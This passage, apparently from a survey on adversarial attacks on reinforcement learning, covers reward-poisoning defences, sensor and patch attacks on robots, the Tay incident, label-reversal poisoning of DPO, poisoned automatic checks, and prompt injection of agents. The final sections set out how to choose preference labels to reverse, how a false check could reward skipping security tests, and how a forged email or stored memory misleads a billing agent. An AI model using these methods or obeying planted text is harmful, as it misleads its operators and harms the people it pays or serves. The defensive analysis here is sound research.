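In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) let the defender learn by trial and error how to guess the attacker's margin. Each round brings a new set of true rewards. The attacker chooses a margin and poisons the rewards, while the defender chooses a guess and uses it to compute a policy. In the experiments, the defender computes this policy with Banihashem and colleagues' method. Afterwards, the defender learns its policy's true score. The attacker has no budget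 limit, sees each guess the defender made, and adapts.

The defender chooses among its guesses with Exp3, a standard algorithm that picks at random but gradually favours the options that have scored well. Its regret, here the shortfall from always using the best single guess, grows no faster than

√(T · D · ln D)

where T is the number of rounds and D the number of guesses. With 20 guesses, and ignoring a constant factor, this is about 770 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.077 per round. After a million rounds it is 0.0077 per round. If the true rewards can change arbitrarily between rounds, no defence can improve on growth with √T, even one that sees all the true rewards at the end of each round.

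One experiment used a task with nine states and two actions, which has 512 possible policies. A learner that ignored the poisoned rewards and used Exp3 to choose among all 512 policies improved only very late. The defender, which compared only 20 guesses, improved much sooner. A defender that never changed its guess kept falling further behind at a steady rate.

The scheme depends on the defender receiving the true score after each round. An attacker who could falsify that score too would teach the defender the wrong guess. Low regret means only that the defender has learned to do about as well as the best guess, which may itself be poor.

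### Losses that grow with the corruption

Other algorithms need only a limit on the total corruption and assume nothing about the attacker's aims. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, gave the first guarantee of this kind for tasks in which an attacker can corrupt both rewards and transitions. They point out that standard learners do most of their exploring early, so an attacker who corrupts the first episodes can make them permanently avoid a good action. Their algorithm runs several learners side by side, each with a different tolerance for corruption, so that the more tolerant ones can correct the others' mistakes.

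Here regret is the total shortfall from the best policy under the true rewards. In Lykouris and colleagues' method it grows roughly as (1 + C)√T + C², where T is the number of episodes and C the amount of corruption. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to

√T + C

Suppose the total reward in an episode is at most 1, T is 10,000 and C is 100. The older bound is then 20,100, which guarantees nothing because the learner can lose at most 10,000. The newer bound is 200, or 0.02 per episode. If C rises to 1,000, the newer bound rises to 0.11 per episode. Both calculations leave out factors that depend on the size of the task and can be large.

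The learner doesn't need to know C, the amount of corruption. Wei and colleagues run copies of an algorithm, each set for a different amount of corruption, and use the copies' results to find out which settings are too low. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) cites a proof that no algorithm can, in general, improve on the bound's dependence on C.

This is consistent with the result of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, whose attacker can redirect any no-regret learner in an attackable environment while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than T. The two groups count corruption differently. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues count only the false rewards that the learner receives, whereas Wei and colleagues count the largest change that the attacker has prepared for any action in each episode, whether or not the learner takes it. If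 an attacker is prepared to penalise every departure from the target policy in every episode, C therefore grows in proportion to T, and the bound is no longer useful.

In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) count only changes to the rewards the learner receives. They study a simpler task with no states, where an action's reward is a weighted sum of its d features and the weights can change from round to round. The attacker sees the learner's action before deciding whether to falsify the reward, so it can target rarely chosen actions. A learner that takes an action 1% of the time typically multiplies each reward from it by 100 to estimate the action's average reward, which also multiplies any change the attacker made by 100. For K actions, their algorithm keeps regret to about √(dT log K) + dC, where T is the number of rounds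 and C is the total change to the rewards received. This is close to the best possible.

However, the learner must be told the attacker's budget C in advance. This is a lot to ask of a defender, but the guarantee depends on it. A learner that knows C can keep trying an action that looks bad until faking all the bad results would have exceeded the attacker's budget.

### Averages that resist extreme values

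A limit on total corruption is of little use if the attacker can falsify a fixed share of the rewards throughout training. Ordinary Q-learning handles this badly because it averages rewards. In the earlier five-state example, one false reward of −199 in every 100 rewards made a move with a true reward of 1 appear to have a reward of −1.

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, replace the ordinary average with a trimmed one:

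1. The learner collects the rewards for each action in each state over a long batch of steps.
2. It sorts half of them and finds a low and a high cut-off, with a small share of the rewards beyond each.
3. It moves any reward in the other half that lies outside the cut-offs to the nearer one, then takes the average.

In the example both cut-offs are 1, so the −199 becomes 1 and the average is correct.

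The attacker in this paper can also falsify the next state that the learner observes. The learner uses that state only to look up the value of its best action, and it knows the range in which that value must lie. A false state can therefore distort the average only a little. The learner updates its Q-table once per batch, and its error shrinks roughly as 1/√T, down to a remainder that more data can't remove. With false rewards alone, this remainder is proportional to the square root of the share of rewards falsified, so four times as many false rewards double it. Maity and Mitra show that this square-root dependence is the best possible.

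The guarantee depends on conditions that might not hold against a real attacker. The rewards the attacker can falsify are chosen at random, so it can't save its changes for the moments that matter most. The learner has to know the probability that a reward can be falsified, which must be below about 8%. The current state and action must always be recorded correctly. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same assumption about states and actions in stored data, for technical simplicity.

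In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) consider a stronger attacker, who chooses a share ε of the training episodes and may rewrite every reward and next state in them. No algorithm can reliably get closer than ε/(2(1 − γ)) to the best policy's return, because the attacker can make one environment look like another that calls for a different policy. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the attacker controls 1% of episodes, this is a shortfall of 0.5 on a scale that runs to 100.

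The paper's learners use policy gradients, which estimate from the recorded episodes how to change the policy's parameters to raise the return, then make that change. One standard version has some resistance to false rewards without modification. If the false rewards are bounded, its shortfall is of order √ε. If they can be of any size, a single episode could dominate the estimate, so the paper adds a filter that removes outliers, and the shortfall is then of order ε^(1/4). This guarantee is weak, since halving the bound on the shortfall requires 16 times fewer corrupted episodes, but the learner doesn't need to know ε.

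Similar methods work on stored data. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses robust least squares, a way of fitting a line that tolerates some false points. One part of its error shrinks as the data set grows. The other part is proportional to the share of corrupted records, so collecting more data of the same quality doesn't reduce it.

Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, use a much simpler filter to protect an agent that controls a radio network. They limit every reward to the range from −2 to 2 and discard any that is more than two standard deviations from the recent average. The average starts from the first ten rewards, which they assume are genuine. They report that the filter preserved the network's performance under attack, and it adds almost no computation.

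The filter would work badly for many other tasks because it compares each reward with all recent rewards instead of with those for the same action. If 99 rewards in 100 are −0.1 and the other is a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the standard deviation is about 0.11. The genuine reward for the goal is then ten standard deviations from the average, so the filter would discard the only reward from which the agent could learn the task.

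### Certificates for poisoned data

The certificates in the previous section cover false observations. A defender can also certify a policy against poisoned training data by having several policies vote. Suppose the defender divides 1,000 recorded runs of a task into 50 groups, trains a separate policy on each, and lets the policies vote on every action. A poisoned run can affect only the policy trained on its group. If 35 policies vote for left and 15 for right, nine poisoned runs can switch at most nine votes, so left still wins by 26 to 24. COPA, a method published in 2022 for agents that learn from stored data, uses votes of this kind.

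The certificate holds whatever the attacker did to those nine runs, including falsifying their rewards. But each policy learns from only 2% of the data, so the vote may perform worse than a single policy trained on all the data.

Tashman and Cherkaoui also mention differential privacy as a defense. The defender adds enough random noise during training that no single record can change the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε. If each record is one run and ε is 0.1, five poisoned runs can change a probability by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Provided returns are never negative, the expected return is then at least 61% of what the same training would have achieved on clean data.

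In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Park, Fazel and Dvijotham point out that most research on such certificates assumes an attacker who alters the data before training begins. But when a system keeps learning from its users' feedback, an attacker can watch the system and adapt.

### Checking the rewards themselves

A defender can also try to stop false rewards from reaching the learner. If the device that measures a reward attaches a cryptographic signature, the learner can reject any reward that someone has altered on the way. A signature doesn't help when the reward is false from the start, such as when a hostile user pretends to be angry at a chatbot.

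If someone can recompute or re-measure the rewards, the defender can audit a sample of them. Xu and colleagues' most damaging attack on the Hopper robot falsified 2% of the rewards. An auditor who checked 150 rewards chosen at random from all of training would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was false, because the chance of missing them all is 0.98^150, or about 5%.

Random checks are less effective against an attacker who needs to falsify fewer rewards as training goes on. The attacker who penalised only the robot's moves into the goal seldom has to falsify a reward once the robot has learned to turn back, so an audit late in training would find little wrong. The defender would do better to check the early rewards that made the robot give up on an action, and could also have the robot retry that action under supervision.

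### Does one defence protect against both attacks?

A smoothness penalty makes a policy respond in the same way to similar observations, but the rest of the training loss still depends on the rewards the learner receives, even if they are false. If false rewards teach a robot to always move left in a corridor whose goal is at the right-hand end, the robot would never reach the goal, but it would pass any test of steadiness because no false observation can change its behaviour.

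Conversely, protecting the rewards doesn't protect a learner against false observations. The robot trapped in the first corridor by a misreported position had learned from true rewards and had the best possible policy for accurate observations, so a perfect defence against poisoning would have produced the same robot. Voting doesn't solve this problem either, because all 50 policies receive the same observation, and a false one can change every vote.

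Maity and Mitra's algorithm comes closest to a joint defence, since it withstands both false rewards and false next states. But it protects only the learning process. After training, an agent that follows the finished Q-table is as vulnerable to false observations as any other agent.

A defender could use a separate method against each attack, but the two methods might interfere with each other. Suppose that, to prepare a robot for false observations, a simulated attacker reports cell 4 while the robot is in cell 2. Moving left from cell 4 normally earns a reward of 1, but the robot receives −0.1 because it is actually in cell 2. If such cases are rare and the learner groups rewards by reported position, a trimmed average will treat the −0.1 as an outlier and replace it with 1, so the robot will learn nothing from the simulated attack.

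The experiments described so far don't settle how well a combination would work. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* comes nearest, but its false rewards were random. None of these experiments tests a defended agent against both deliberate reward poisoning during training and a deliberate attack on its observations afterwards.

### Why the best defence can be hard to compute

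McMahan and colleagues asked how hard it is to find the best defence, meaning the policy with the highest return under the worst attack on it. The problem is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify observations, even if the defender accepts a policy that is only close to the best or considers only policies without memory.

The proof shows that the problem is hard even when the attacker has only one permitted report for each state and the defender knows what it is. Suppose this attacker reports cell 4 whenever the robot is in cell 2 or cell 4. The robot must then follow the same rule in both cells. Finding the best set of such rules amounts to planning in an environment where different states look the same, which earlier research had shown to be NP-hard.

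The defender can't work out the rules one at a time, because the best action for the report "cell 4" depends on which cell the robot is more likely to be in, and that depends on its rules for every other report. With 30 possible reports and two actions, there are more than a billion combinations of rules. NP-hardness concerns the most difficult cases, so it doesn't rule out good defences for particular tasks.

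If the agent always sees the true state, the defender can work backwards from the last step. Take an attacker who replaces actions and wants the return to be as low as possible. The best return that the agent can guarantee from step h onwards, with no discounting, is

Vₕ(s) = max over a of min over a† in B(s, a) of [r(s, a†) + Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a†) Vₕ₊₁(s′)]

where B(s, a) contains the actions that the attacker may substitute for a. At the last step there is no future to consider, so the defender finds the attacker's worst reply to each action and picks the action that survives it best. These values then serve for the step before, and so on back to the start. Each state can be solved separately, and the work grows only polynomially with the size of the task.

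The same method covers true-state and reward attacks if there are finitely many possible rewards. It gives an optimal Markovian defence, which depends only on the current state and the time step. In the 10-by-10 grid with lava, the defended agent took a path between the two unguarded regions and scored 3, the same as without an attack.

This doesn't show that reward poisoning is easier to resist than false observations. In McMahan and colleagues' model, the agent commits to a policy, and a reward attack then changes the reward it receives for each action. The agent tries to maximize the total of these altered rewards. A victim of reward poisoning instead wants to maximize the true rewards, but has only false ones to learn from. The backward calculation also starts from the true reward r(s, a), which a poisoned learner doesn't know.

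## What access does each attacker need, and how realistic is it?

The attacks a defender should prepare for depend on what an attacker can access. A state-perturbation attacker has to change what a deployed agent observes, usually many times and fast enough to keep up with the agent. A reward poisoner has to influence training, which may end months before anyone uses the agent.

| | State perturbation | Reward poisoning |
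|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must change | The policy's input, or the scene in front of the sensor | The rewards, or whatever produces them |
| How often | Typically between a quarter of the steps and all of them, for as long as the harm is to last | As few as 2% of training steps, or once if the data are in storage |
| How fast | Before the agent's next action, unless the attacker prepares the change in advance | Before the learner's next update, with no hurry if the data are in storage |
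| What the attacker must know | The policy's weights, a substitute policy, or recordings of normal behaviour | Anything from the full Q-table to just the state, action and reward at each step |
| Usual limit | Size of the change to each number in the observation | Size, number or total of the changes to the rewards |
| Traces | Odd inputs, if anyone records them | False rewards in the training records, and a different policy |
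| How long the harm lasts | Until the false observations stop, apart from damage already done | Until the agent relearns from true rewards |

Traces of both attacks are easy to miss because both pass a common security check, which compares the installed software with the version its maker released. State perturbation leaves the policy's weights unchanged, and reward poisoning teaches the policy the wrong behaviour before release, so the weights match in both cases. To detect state perturbation, an investigator would need recordings of what the agent observed to compare with another sensor's data. Detecting reward poisoning would require the rewards used in training, to compare with rewards recomputed from the same states and actions.

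### Budgets in different units

Comparing the limit ε on observations with the limit Δ on rewards doesn't show which attacker is more powerful, or by how much. For example, an attacker with a Δ of 0.1 isn't a hundred times as powerful as one with an ε of 0.001.

Part of the difficulty is that the size of a change depends on the units. If a programmer stores pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 becomes 0.255, although the picture is the same. Multiplying every reward in the five-cell corridor by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged, but the smallest change that can teach the robot to turn back in cell 2 rises from 0.182 to 1.82.

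Dividing each limit by the range of its signal removes the units but doesn't measure how much harm an attacker can do. In the corridor with the goal in cell 5, false positions did no harm, while changing rewards by about 14% of their range could trap the robot. With the goal in cell 3, the reverse was true. The harm a given ε allows depends on how sharply the policy reacts to its input, while the harm a given Δ allows depends on the gaps between Q-values, the discount factor and how often the agent receives the false rewards. An ε also applies separately to each of the 28,224 numbers that Huang and colleagues' Atari agents took in, whereas Δ applies to one number per step.

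It is more useful to compare how much true reward is lost and what the attacker had to do to cause that loss. In the Hopper experiments, a learned adversary that altered every observation cut the return by 80%, while Xu and colleagues' action evasion attack cut it by 98% with 12,000 false rewards. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the first attacker would make 12,000 changes in 12 full-length episodes and would have to keep going to sustain the loss, while the second could stop. These figures can't be used to rank the attacks, because the robots had learned with different algorithms and the false rewards were far outside the normal range.

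### Tampering inside the sensor pipeline

A sensor reading passes through several pieces of hardware and software before it reaches the policy. Demontis and colleagues point out that a driverless car's sensors need their own software and its components communicate over internal networks, any of which may have a security flaw. Luu and colleagues describe a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts the data on the way. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests installing a virus in the software that processes a camera's photographs. Either way, the attacker has to break into a computer system before attacking the policy.

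Where the attacker breaks in also matters. An attacker who uses Huang and colleagues' smallest perturbations has to add them after any rounding to 8 bits, close to the policy. Someone with access that deep might also be able to replace the agent's actions, which does at least as much harm. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) rules this out by assuming that its attacker can read the agent's memory but not write to it, on the grounds that letting the attacker change the agent's inner workings would be too strong an assumption. State perturbation therefore makes most sense for an attacker who controls a camera, or the link from it, but nothing closer to the policy.

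In the same paper, the attack must run in real time, and the attacker can't reset the environment or return to an earlier state. A camera that takes 50 pictures a second leaves 20 milliseconds for each. AAT, an attack by He and colleagues, needed 2.2 milliseconds per perturbation in Breakout, so speed alone needn't stop an attacker with suitable hardware. An attacker can also compute perturbations beforehand. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations* uses ones that don't depend on the current state or observation, so the attacker doesn't need to compute a new one for each picture.

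He and colleagues make a much stronger claim about access. Their white-box attacker collects the victim's altered states, actions and rewards to train the attack. They call this access "common and easily satisfied in the real world" because, they argue, an attacker can typically see all three while launching an attack. Their experiments don't test this claim, because they used Atari games, simulated control tasks and a football simulator, where the experimenter can read everything.

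The access these attacks require may be hard to get. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (Buddareddygari, Zhang et al., 2021) treats full access to an agent's observations at all times as a demanding assumption, and presents an attack designed to avoid it. Someone standing beside a robot can see roughly where it is, but can't read the exact numbers its policy receives, let alone change them. A white-box attacker also needs the policy's weights. A deployed robot may not calculate a reward at all, in which case a reward-poisoning attacker has nothing to change.

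The claim is more plausible when the attacker is preparing the attack. An attacker who buys the same robot, or downloads the same policy, can record as much as they like on their own copy, but they still need a way to change what the victim's copy observes.

Fan and colleagues show how little an attacker may need to know. Their attack learns from 20 recorded runs of normal, safe driving or flying, plus practice in a similar environment. It doesn't use the victim's weights or gradients, or test inputs on the victim. In simulation, the median attack did about as much damage when the recordings came from a different controller for the same task instead of from the victim.

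Their tests on the small track robot compared attackers with and without access to its policy. Each run lasted up to 300 steps, and all the attacks had the same limit on the size of each change. The cost in the table is the percentage of steps on which the robot broke a speed or turning limit or was no longer driving because it had left the track. The rival attack in the table tries to change the robot's action as much as possible.

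| Attack | Access to the robot's policy | Runs that left the track | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random changes | None | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Largest change of action | None | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Fan and colleagues' attack | None | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Largest change of action | Gradients | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Fan and colleagues' attack | Gradients | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

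Keeping the policy secret protected the robot fairly well against the rival attack but much less against Fan and colleagues'. Secrecy did not restrict the access their attack depended on. The attack ran on the same workstation as the policy and altered 130 numbers: 128 that summarised the camera image, plus the forward speed and the rate of turn. Fan and colleagues assume that the attacker has already compromised this part of the system, and they didn't try to fool the camera itself. Their experiment therefore measures the damage after a break-in, not how hard the break-in would be.

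Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked a larger machine, the four-legged robot ANYmal. Its controller was one of the most robust available and had served in a competition for robots exploring underground sites. They trained a neural network to make the robot fall. The network could send false walking commands of up to 0.5 metres per second along each axis and misreport the robot's orientation by up to 3 degrees. They kept these signals smooth with a penalty during training, because real sensor errors seldom jump from one extreme to the other. The false signals made the real robot lose its balance on flat ground.

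Shi and colleagues present this as a way to test robots, and they chose limits that match conditions a robot might meet in ordinary use. An orientation error of a few degrees can occur without an attacker, but the harmful sequence of errors is much less likely to arise by chance, because the attacker chose each error after reading the robot's state. In simulation the attacker could also push the robot, which is a true-state attack, but they left the pushes out of the tests on the real robot.

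### Changing the scene instead

An attacker who can't get into the sensor pipeline can put something in front of the sensor. Demontis and colleagues describe printed stickers, called adversarial patches, which need no access to the sensors. The attacker does the computation in advance and then only has to place the sticker.

A flat sticker looks different from every angle, which is a problem when the camera is on a robot's wrist. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, therefore designed a pattern to cover a whole object. Their victim was a simulated gripper that had learned by reinforcement learning to reach for a can of tomato soup. The attack object was a mustard bottle whose surface pattern drew the gripper towards it. To find the pattern, they repeatedly did the following:

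1. They placed the bottle and gripper in positions from which the robot would normally reach the can.
2. They let the policy act for ten steps and recorded what the camera saw.
3. They calculated how each point on the bottle's surface should change to turn the gripper towards the bottle and shift the policy's attention away from the can.
4. They averaged these changes over the different views and updated the pattern.

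Lee and colleagues developed the pattern using distant views first, which show only coarse features, and gradually moved to close ones. This took about five hours on one graphics card. They needed the policy's weights, but they report that the pattern also worked against policies whose weights they hadn't used, and on a real robot.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) found a single patch that works against several robot policies. The attacker places the patch near the object whose handling they want to disrupt, and can switch targets by moving it, without recomputing it. The paper tested five policies in simulation, and two printed patches also disrupted a real robot's work. Its main text gives no success rate for the real robot.

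These attacks resemble both false observations and changes to the true state. The sticker is really there, and the camera reports it accurately, so strictly speaking the attacker has changed the environment. But a sticker on a table doesn't alter what happens when the gripper moves left. It does harm only by changing the action the policy chooses, just as a false observation does. The mustard bottle is harder to classify, because a solid object can also block the gripper's path. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could put a plain bottle in the same place. Any damage that also occurs with the plain bottle comes from the obstacle or its ordinary appearance, and the rest comes from the pattern.

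Where a misleading picture comes from matters more to the defender than what the attack is called. A cryptographic signature on the camera's data would reveal that an intruder had altered the picture on its way to the policy, but a picture of a real sticker would pass the check. To counter the sticker, the defender would have to inspect the scene or train the policy to cope with strange objects.

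Sometimes the attacker can act as another player in the victim's environment. The opponent in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) won simulated robot games by moving in ways that disrupted its victim's play, even though the victim's observations were accurate. Training the opponent didn't require access to the victim's weights, but it did require playing against the victim many times. It took less than 3% as many steps as training the victim had.

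### Who can write the rewards?

If a system learns from its users' behaviour, they can influence its rewards without breaking into it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of recommender systems that treat clicks, purchases or viewing time as rewards. Xu and colleagues warn that a user could deliberately supply false rewards, but the attacker in their experiments can alter the reward at any step of training. A user sees only their own session, and if the system records clicks as 0 or 1, they cannot change a reward by anything close to the 25 that ruined the Hopper robot.

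How realistic an attack is also depends on how much data the attacker must falsify. If a service records a million clicks a day, falsifying 2% of them would take 20,000 false clicks a day. Targeting one obscure product is easier. If 50 genuine customers have rated it, 50 false ratings would make up half of the total, however large the service is.

Someone who supplies a set of recorded runs has much more access, because they can edit any reward in it before the customer starts training and can plan all the changes together. *Poison Training Data*, an entry in the catalogue of AI attacks kept by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists two ways to introduce poisoned data, either through the supply chain or after gaining access to the system.

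Many robots learn in simulators, where a few lines of code compute the reward. No outsider handles the reward between the simulator and the robot, so a supplier or intruder would have to change the simulator to alter it. An attacker who succeeded would have the kind of access that Xu and colleagues assume, including a view of every step.

Timing limits an attacker during live training. Xu and colleagues criticise a 2020 attack in which the attacker looks at a whole batch of experience before choosing which rewards to falsify. If the agent updates after every step, it has already learned from the earlier rewards by the time the attacker decides.

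An insider at the company that trains the agent may be able to change the rewards, the training code or the finished weights. Replacing the weights is more direct, but the company could detect it by comparing them with its own copy. False rewards produce a policy that appears to have come from normal training, but the insider would still have to hide them from colleagues who might inspect the training records.

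Most of these routes close when training ends but reopen if the maker collects new data and retrains. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a car maker might regularly update a deployed driving policy, as makers do with other software. An attacker who missed the original training could then try to influence the next update.

### Was Tay a victim of reward poisoning?

In the robot demonstrations, researchers attacked their own machines. Zhang and colleagues cite a real incident involving the chatbot Tay as an example of the danger to reinforcement learning.

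Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day. By then it had posted more than 93,000 messages, some of them racist, antisemitic or abusive. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Nobody disputes that users set out to make the chatbot offensive, but it's much less clear how they succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues' source is Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016), a study of how people perceived Tay. *Talking to Bots* describes Tay as having "complex learning algorithms" and says that, like its Chinese predecessor XiaoIce, it could store and search past conversations and use them to rank possible replies. It doesn't mention a reward. Neff and Nagy state that they did not set out to show how Tay worked internally or why it became antisocial, so their paper can't settle the question.

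Other accounts suggest a simpler mechanism. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that Tay recorded strings of words, cut them up and reassembled them. He doubted that this should be called "learning". According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, many of the offensive messages came from users who told Tay to "repeat after me", and it isn't publicly known whether Microsoft built in this ability or Tay learned it.

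A message that Tay merely echoed is closer to a manipulated input than to poisoning, because the chatbot needn't have learned anything. But according to MITRE's case file, as PromptRiskDB reproduces it, users filled Tay's data with offensive language through the same command, and Tay later repeated that language unprompted to innocent users. If so, the effect outlasted the attackers' conversations, and the attack was data poisoning.

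None of these accounts shows that Tay learned from rewards. The attack would have been reward poisoning if, for example, Tay had treated enthusiastic replies as a reward and learned to write whatever attracted them. Tay is therefore poor evidence that anyone has carried out reward poisoning outside a laboratory, although it is a documented case of users corrupting a public chatbot.

### False preferences in language-model training

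Attackers have a clearer route to the learning signal in language models, because many of these models learn from people's judgements. In ordinary RLHF, those judgements train a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly to make the preferred answers more likely. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies an attacker who reverses some of the stored comparisons before DPO begins. This closely resembles reward poisoning, but DPO has no separate reward for a defender to check.

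The analysis covers simple "log-linear" policies, which choose between answers by adding up weighted features. For these policies, the effect of reversing a label is easy to calculate because the label's pull on the policy changes by the same amount whatever probability the formula gives each answer. Suppose that, during training, the formula gives answer A an 80% chance of being preferred to answer B. A label in favour of A then pulls the policy towards A with a strength of 0.2, the gap between 80% and 100%. The reversed label pulls towards B with a strength of 0.8, so reversing the label changes the pull by 1. If the chance were 60%, the strengths would be 0.4 and 0.6, and the change would again be 1.

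The actual change is this 1 multiplied by β, a constant in the training method, and by the difference between the two answers' features. None of these depends on what the policy has learned so far, so the attacker can calculate the effect of every possible reversal in advance. The attacker then has to find a set of reversals whose effects add up to the change needed for training to produce the target policy.

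This also gives a minimum number of reversals. The features of each answer have a length of at most 1, so a single reversal can supply a push of at most 2β. If the attacker needs a push of length 3 and β is 0.1, they need at least 3/0.2 = 15 reversals. They may need more if the available pushes point in different directions, and sometimes no set of reversals is enough. The paper gives conditions under which a defender can be sure that no attack with K reversals will succeed.

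Finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general, so the paper offers two approximate methods. One uses techniques from the geometry of lattices and suits small data sets. The other is greedy: at each step it picks the label whose push points most nearly in the direction still needed. The experiments used real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data set:

| Method tested | Comparisons | Reversals in the planted attack | Share |
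|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice method | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| Greedy method | 401 | 10 | 2.5% |

On the set of 50, both methods found exactly the seven labels the experimenters had chosen. The lattice method took about 0.7 seconds and the greedy one about a seven-thousandth of a second. Training on the altered labels produced a policy 0.224 away from the one trained on clean labels and about 0.012 from the target.

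These small budgets come from experiments in which a solution always existed, because the experimenters first chose which labels to reverse and then defined the target by the result. An attacker who starts with a harmful behaviour in mind might need many more reversals, or find that no set of reversals works. The victim was also a log-linear model. In larger neural networks, the effect of a reversal generally depends on what the model has learned so far, which makes the attack harder to plan.

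The attacker also needs broad access. To choose the best labels to reverse, it has to know the whole data set and the features. If 20 people had shared the 401 comparisons equally, each would have labelled about 20, so one dishonest annotator would be unlikely to have been assigned all ten that mattered, whereas the supplier of the data could reverse any of them.

Adding false comparisons may be easier than changing existing ones, since the attacker can also write the answers being compared. But the paper cites a 2025 theoretical analysis in which the number of added comparisons has to grow in proportion to the size of the original data set.

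### Rewards from automatic checks

Language models also learn from rewards that a program calculates. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's answer with a stored solution, and for a programming task, it runs tests. Annotators don't supply these rewards, so an attacker would target the stored solutions, the tests or the checking program.

If training uses each problem in 10 rounds and the model makes 16 attempts per round, a single wrong solution in the answer key affects 160 rewards. But the model might learn very little from a wrong solution chosen at random. Many training methods compare each attempt with the others at the same problem, so if every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from. The attacker would do better with a false check that rewards something the model already does occasionally, such as skipping a security test in its code.

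This reasoning follows from the way the training works, and the label-reversal experiments didn't test it. The *COBALT* experiments with incorrect tests come closer to testing it, but the models' weights were fixed, so the results don't show what a model would learn from false feedback in training.

### When an agent reads malicious text

A language-model agent may read web pages, emails and documents while it works. An attacker needs no access to the model or its training to leave misleading text where the agent will find it. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes this technique. The text may contain false information or instructions to the agent. Planting instructions is known as prompt injection.

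This is much like a state-perturbation attack. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and an attacker sends it a forged email with a new account number for a supplier. The email causes a wrong payment without changing the agent's weights, so if the agent has no memory of the email, it will pay the next genuine bill correctly. MITRE's use of "poisoning" for this technique is confusing because in NIST's terms data poisoning affects training.

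The comparison is weaker when the malicious text is an instruction. An agent may correctly read an email that says "forward all invoices to this address" and still make the mistake of obeying a stranger's text as if it came from the person it works for. A defence that restores the true observation would leave the email unchanged, because the email is real. In this respect, malicious text is more like a sticker in front of a camera than tampering inside the pipeline.

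The usual perturbation budgets don't suit text either. A limit of ε on each pixel keeps the false picture close to the true one, but changing one word in a sentence can reverse its meaning, and an attacker may be free to write a whole page. Certificates for small perturbations therefore offer little help. A defender can more usefully limit what the agent may do after reading text from strangers, for instance by requiring a person to approve any change of account number.

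The harm can also outlast the attack. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers attackers who get an agent to store instructions or preferences in its memory, which can persistently change its behaviour. If the billing agent had saved the forged account number, it would keep paying the attacker after someone deleted the email. Its owner could fix that by clearing the memory. But if the developer had already used records of the agent's work to train its successor, the new model might have learned the false number or the habit of obeying such emails, and clearing the old agent's memory wouldn't change the new model's weights.
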